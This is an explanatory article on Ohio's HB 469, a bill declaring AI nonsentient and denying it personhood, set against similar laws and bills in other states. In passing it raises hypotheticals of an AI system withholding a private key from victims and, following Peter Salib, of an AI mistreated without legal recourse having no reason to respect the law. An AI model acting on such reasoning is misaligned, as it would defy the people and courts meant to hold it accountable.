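The victim would face much the same difficulty today, because Ohio courts do not treat AI systems as parties that people can sue. HB 469 would make it worse by stopping judges from adapting the law if such a case arose. Courts might still get around the problem by hearing a claim against the bitcoin itself, since they can sometimes hear claims against property without a living owner before them, and seizing it would not necessarily mean holding the AI system liable. But somebody would still need the private key, the secret code that releases the funds, and the system might hold the only copy.

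The case therefore depends on an AI system that will not pay voluntarily but will obey a court. Such a system would be rare, which makes it a weak basis for a statute. A modest fix would let courts reach assets an AI system controls when they cannot identify a responsible person, without making the system a legal person.

The writer also argues, following the law professor Peter Salib, that an intelligent system with no legal way to escape bad treatment has no reason to respect the law. This argument applies to any system that pursues goals and responds to incentives, whether or not it feels anything, so declaring AI nonsentient doesn't rebut it. Claggett could reply that having property and lawyers would make a dangerous system more dangerous.

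A third problem in the post is that if Michigan someday allowed AI directors, it is unclear whether Ohio would have to honor a contract one of them signed. Courts ordinarily apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, including who sits on its board. Section 1357.04 covers "any corporation" and leaves open whether it is meant to override that practice.

### Do the liability rules need the declaration?

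A company sued over its AI system might argue that the system made its own choice. Courts sometimes excuse a defendant when another person's deliberate act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Blocking this defense is probably the best practical argument for the declaration, because a machine without a mind can't make a choice of its own.

Section 1357.06 already rules out that defense, however, because it makes no exception for systems that think or feel. Employers are likewise liable for many wrongs committed by employees, who are plainly conscious and make their own decisions.

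Denying AI systems personhood does less for victims than Steinhauser and Crisp suggested. If Ohio made an AI system a legal person, a statute could still hold the company that deployed it liable alongside the system. The denial is a simple precaution, but section 1357.06 provides most of the protection for victims.

Claggett could therefore drop the statements about sentience and consciousness and keep everything that Steinhauser and Crisp praised. This would address Rost's objections and most of Alexander's and Simon's. It would not address TechNet's objection to the liability rules, and the bill would lose the part closest to Claggett's religious reasons for proposing it.

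### After the hearings

The promised amendments have not appeared in the official record. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation Committee Meeting* (2025) lists an amendment on November 13 to House Bill 392, which would protect the use of computing resources, but none to HB 469. Later that month, Claggett told State Affairs that most of the AI bills before his committee had already been amended and would probably change again in the new year. In February 2026, the Statehouse News Bureau found that none of the AI bills it had examined, including HB 469, was close to passing.

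It is hard to blame this delay on opponents, because Claggett runs the committee and has a large say in what it hears. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Announcement of Committee Meeting* (2026), the agenda for May 19, listed foreign-made drones, unclaimed digital assets and a fifth hearing on the right to repair electronic devices, but not HB 469. Claggett may have lacked the votes, or may never have finished the rewrite.

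In December 2025, President Trump gave Ohio's leaders another reason to hesitate when he signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. According to Axios' *How states are policing AI in health care*, the order told the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws. It also asked for a federal framework to propose to Congress and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that passed "onerous" AI rules.

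An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so Ohio could still pass HB 469, though it risked a lawsuit or lost money. As with federal preemption, the bill's liability rules would be the more likely target.

The order divided Ohio's politicians and businesses. Senator Louis Blessing, a Republican, and Representative Christine Cockley, a Democrat, both filed resolutions against it, according to WDTN's *Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution* (2025). The Ohio Chamber of Commerce thought states had understandable reasons to protect their citizens, but shared the president's wish for a single, light national standard.

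When WCPO asked House Speaker Matt Huffman in May 2026 why the AI bills had not moved, he said that lawmakers found the technology hard to understand and that a state rule on AI would have effects beyond Ohio. Those effects could invite a challenge under the U.S. Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. The Justice Department and the AI company xAI were already fighting Colorado in court over its law on algorithmic discrimination.

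Huffman's answer suggests that federal pressure made legislative leaders more cautious about AI bills in general, but it is much weaker evidence about HB 469, which had its last hearing a month before the order. Claggett's committee also kept working on other AI measures after the order. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Lawmakers pitch study panel to guide state AI regulations* describes a planned hearing on House Bill 524, which would penalize companies whose AI models encourage users to harm themselves or others, and possible further amendments to House Bill 392.

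Efforts to address harm to children and AI-made sexual images also had more powerful supporters than efforts to define AI's legal status. Governor Mike DeWine called for civil and criminal penalties in his March 2026 State of the State address. Senate President Rob McColley told WCPO he favored a law against AI-generated pornographic material, but the bills on these issues stalled too.

As of November 9, 2026, the Ohio House's page for HB 469 still showed three hearings and no vote. Trau reported that day that Ohio was unlikely to pass AI regulations before the end of the year. Ford (2026) reported in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* that eight AI bills were waiting in Claggett's committee. Buchanan (2026) wrote in *What we're watching at the Ohio Statehouse as term nears end* that abortion, gun rights and data centers were among the subjects dominating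 the end of the term.

To become law before the term ends, HB 469 would have to pass Claggett's committee, the full House, a Senate committee and the full Senate, then go to the governor, all within a few weeks. Legislators sometimes save time in December by adding one bill's text to another that is further along. There is no sign that anyone has tried this with HB 469.

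## How does the bill compare with other states' measures on AI personhood?

While HB 469 was in committee, Tennessee joined Idaho, North Dakota and Utah in denying AI legal personhood. Those four laws are far shorter than Claggett's bill, and they don't declare AI nonsentient or assign liability for harm it causes. Missouri legislators have proposed bills that do all three and share most of HB 469's wording, but these have failed two years in a row.

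| State and measure | Year | What it denies AI | Liability rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | 2022 | Personhood | None | Law |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | 2023 | Inclusion in the word "person" | None | Law |
| Utah HB 249 | 2024 | Personhood | None | Law |
| Tennessee SB 837 | 2026 | Inclusion in the word "person" | None | Law |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | 2026 | Personhood | None | Passed House, stalled in Senate |
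| Missouri HB 1462 | 2025 | Sentience, personhood, marriage, company office, property | Yes | Died in House |
| Missouri HBs 1746 and 1769 | 2026 | Same as HB 1462 | Yes, with a risk-management standard | Passed committee, not enacted |
| Missouri SB 1012 | 2026 | Sentience, personhood, marriage, company office | Yes, treating AI as a product | Passed Senate, rejected in House committee |
| Ohio HB 469 | 2025 | Same as HB 1462 | Yes | In committee |

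### Laws that only deny personhood

Unlike HB 469, the Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws cover animals and nature as well as AI. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the law professor Matthew Liebman describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as a reaction to campaigns for the legal rights of nonhumans. New Zealand, for example, recognizes the Whanganui River as a legal person. In 2020, a federal court voided a measure in Toledo, Ohio, that gave rights to Lake Erie.

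Idaho's first attempt, by the Republican representative Tammy Nichols, would have denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that cover human beings and, arguably, corporations. On March 1, 2022, Nichols came back with a corrected bill that specified "nonhuman animals" and protected the status of companies and municipalities. Under it, AI and the other listed things "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) records that the bill passed the House 50–17 and the Senate 30–5, and that the governor signed it on March 31.

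Nichols acknowledged that nobody was seeking personhood for nonhumans in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". She said the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared legal rights for livestock. For an example involving AI, she cited a planned Texas brothel whose backers, she said, wanted to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman considers such stories apocryphal.

North Dakota's lawmakers began with a bill that would have denied personhood even to corporations and government bodies, then replaced it with a definition. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), the term "person" "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The House approved the final text 85–5 and the Senate 47–0. The governor signed it on April 11, 2023, according to Plural's bill-tracking page *HB 1361* (2023).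 The definition governs how courts read the word in other North Dakota statutes, but as Liebman points out, it does not forbid anyone to grant personhood.

The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars public bodies, including courts and the legislature itself, from granting or recognizing legal personhood for eleven categories of things, which include AI, weather and astronomical objects. The House passed the bill 58–11 on January 30, 2024, and the Senate passed it 19–6 on February 15. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reported that the Senate vote followed party lines. The governor signed the bill on March 20.

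The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing in part that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the suit that May, ruling the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide. Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review a year later, called the case pending, so the group may have appealed. The dismissal left open whether a legislature may take the question of personhood away from judges, as HB 469 would.

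Tennessee's law is the only one of the four that concerns machines alone. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), which announced the bill, cites companies that named robots as chief executives, as well as candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office. The original bill also defined "life" and limited "natural person" to living members of the human species, which could have affected disputes unrelated to machines.

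The Senate replaced all of this with a single rule that the word "person" in the Tennessee Code "does not include artificial intelligence", algorithms, software, hardware "or any type of machine", according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The Senate passed the bill 26–6 on April 6, 2026, and the House passed it 93–2 two days later, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026). Governor Bill Lee signed it that month, as the same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists it as Public Chapter 781.

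The final text of Tennessee's measure does not mention company officers, so it would stop a Tennessee company from naming a robot as chief executive only if another statute requires the post to be held by a "person". Ohio's HB 469 would void the appointment directly.

Idaho's law has a similar gap. Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI. A corporation controlled by an AI system can still be a person in Idaho, even though the system itself cannot. Claggett's longer bill would at least make that arrangement harder in Ohio by banning AI officers and managers, which the short laws do not do.

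### Oklahoma and the bills that copied Utah

Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill much like Idaho's, House Bill 3546, by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would have denied personhood to AI systems, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, while protecting existing corporations. High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quotes its sponsor, the Republican Cody Maynard, as saying he had to do "a lot of education with people on why we need these". He may bring a version back, although he can file only eight bills a year.

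Maynard's reasons closely resemble Claggett's. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and that companies should not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI". But his bill would have left liability for accidents to existing law. He believed the bill was safe from President Trump's order against state AI rules because it did not regulate how businesses use AI. That argument does not apply to HB 469, whose liability and oversight rules mainly cover businesses.

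Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that he shared Maynard's concern about blame but thought other questions were more pressing. In some states, he said, there is "real confusion" over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and the liability rules for the two differ greatly. HB 469 addresses that question, though it doesn't clearly answer it, whereas the Oklahoma bill would not have addressed it.

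According to Rost, bills in South Carolina and Washington use Utah's definitions and its list of eleven categories. Washington's sponsor, Representative Hunter Abell, introduced his bill after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. He called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Rost described both bills as pending in June 2026, but his list of pending bills also included Tennessee's, which had become law in April. In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, made a proposal on AI personhood in September 2026.

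### The Missouri bill behind the shared wording

Representative Amato introduced House Bill 1462 in Missouri on February 25, 2025, seven months before Claggett introduced HB 469. The Missouri bill died that May (BillTrack50, 2025). Its short title is the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" (Missouri House of Representatives, *House Bill No. 1462*), while Ohio's bill has none. The two bills otherwise cover the same subjects in the same order, from definitions through marriage, company officers, property and liability to the duty to report serious incidents, and most sentences match nearly word for word.

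| Subject | Missouri HB 1462 | Ohio HB 469 |
|---|---|---|
| "Emergent properties" | "unanticipated or higher-level behaviors or functionalities" arising from "complex internal algorithms" | The same words |
| Calling a system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" | "Merely labeling" it so "shall not excuse or diminish" liability | Labeling it so "does not, on its own, excuse or diminish" liability |
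| Blaming the AI | "Any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system shall be void" | "any attempt to hold an AI system liable is void" |
| Parent companies | Courts "may pierce the corporate veil" if any of three conditions holds | No veil-piercing liability "unless" the claimant shows any of the three |

The Ohio and Missouri bills were probably not written independently. Both define "emergent properties" and then never use the term, which is less likely to be a coincidence than their shared ban on AI marriages. Ohio's definition of the term also ends with a semicolon, like most of the definitions in Missouri's list, while the other definitions in the Ohio General Assembly's text end with periods. Claggett's bill may derive from Amato's, or both may derive from an earlier model. Rost notes that advocates commonly give the same model bill to legislators in several states.

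The change to the clause on labels matters little, because "merely" in Missouri's version means much the same as "on its own" in Ohio's. Under either version, a company can still present evidence of real safety work.

The change to the clause on blame matters more. Missouri's wording is aimed at a defendant who blames the machine, which is the conduct Claggett complained about when he spoke of people hiding behind one, whereas Ohio's is aimed at a claimant who tries to sue the machine, which hardly anyone does. A separate section of HB 469 still makes the owner or user responsible, so a company could not escape responsibility by blaming its AI. But Missouri's sentence expresses Claggett's purpose better, and he could restore it.

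Ohio's version of the veil-piercing rule is also less favorable to injured people. Missouri's wording would let a court hold a parent company liable if any one of the three conditions was met and the AI system had caused "significant harm". Ohio's version helps claimants by dropping the significant-harm requirement, but it rewrites the rule as a protection for parent companies and leaves unclear whether proving one condition is enough to overcome it. Missouri's phrase "may pierce" would have avoided most of this doubt.

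### Missouri's second attempt

In 2026, Missouri legislators filed several new versions of Amato's bill. Representative Miller's *House Bill No. 1746* reused its title and opening definition, and Senator Moon filed a similar measure, *Senate Bill No. 859*. The House Emerging Issues Committee combined Miller's bill with House Bill 1769, rewrote it and approved the result 10–0. Nobody spoke against the original version at the hearing.

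The Missouri House of Representatives' committee summary, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, shows changes that would also help with problems in HB 469. The rewritten bill replaces "owner", which includes developers in Ohio's bill, with "deployer". It also defines "end-user", whereas Ohio's bill leaves "user" undefined. The summary no longer mentions veil-piercing.

The committee also specified that a company could show it had met its duty of "proper oversight" by following Missouri standards for AI risk management based on the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. If someone then sued the company for negligence, it would face neither criminal liability nor punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. The summary does not say the company would be exempt from paying ordinary compensation.

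This gives companies a reason to take precautions and gives judges something to measure them against. HB 469 provides neither. However, a company could follow a general standard, release a dangerous system anyway, and still be protected. Even so, the exchange seems reasonable for Ohio to copy, since victims could apparently still claim their actual losses.

The bill made little progress after the unanimous vote. BillTrack50 (2026) shows a House version of the act still in committee on February 26 and records no later passage by the House. According to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), the only AI provision the legislature passed that year was a ban on advertising AI systems as able to provide therapy or diagnose mental illness.

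### A bill that did too much

Missouri's Senate Bill 1012, sponsored by Republican Joe Nicola, went further. Besides declaring AI nonsentient and denying it personhood, the bill required disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI and set criminal penalties for omitting them. It also required companies that run companion chatbots to report users' suicidal thoughts to the state each year. The Jefferson County Leader reported that the Senate passed the bill 20–10 without floor debate.

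The House Emerging Issues Committee rejected Nicola's bill on May 12, 2026, six days after the Senate vote. The Columbia Missourian reported that the committee's vote was unanimous and that opponents complained of drafting errors and "a wide range of unrelated mandates". The same committee had unanimously approved a declaration of nonsentience earlier that year, so the declaration was probably not the reason it rejected the bill.

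NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed SB 1012 mainly because of its liability rules. In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), its vice president Amy Bos objected that anyone who "substantially modifies, fine-tunes, retrains, or materially alters" an AI system would count as its developer. She argued that a company that fixed a security flaw could then be liable for everything the system did afterward. That reads the definition too broadly, since most security fixes are not substantial modifications, but a small firm that retrains a large company's model for its own customers would have reason to worry.

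Bos also argued that the clause on "ethically trained" systems would discourage spending on safety, because careful companies would get no reduction in liability. This objection is weak when applied to HB 469, because the bill's wording only stops companies from using the label itself as a defense.

Bos objected mainly to a section declaring AI systems to be "products" for purposes of product liability. Ohio's bill has no such provision. She called the classification "fatal to the bill", arguing that courts developed the tests for defective products with physical goods in mind, while AI systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed. She also objected to a ban on contracts that limit a company's liability, because companies use such limits to keep their risks insurable.

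Bos is right that a developer cannot foresee everything a complex system will do, but a customer usually knows even less, and a bystander may not know the system exists. If the developer does not pay for harm it could not foresee, the loss falls on the customer or the bystander, and Bos proposed no other way to divide it.
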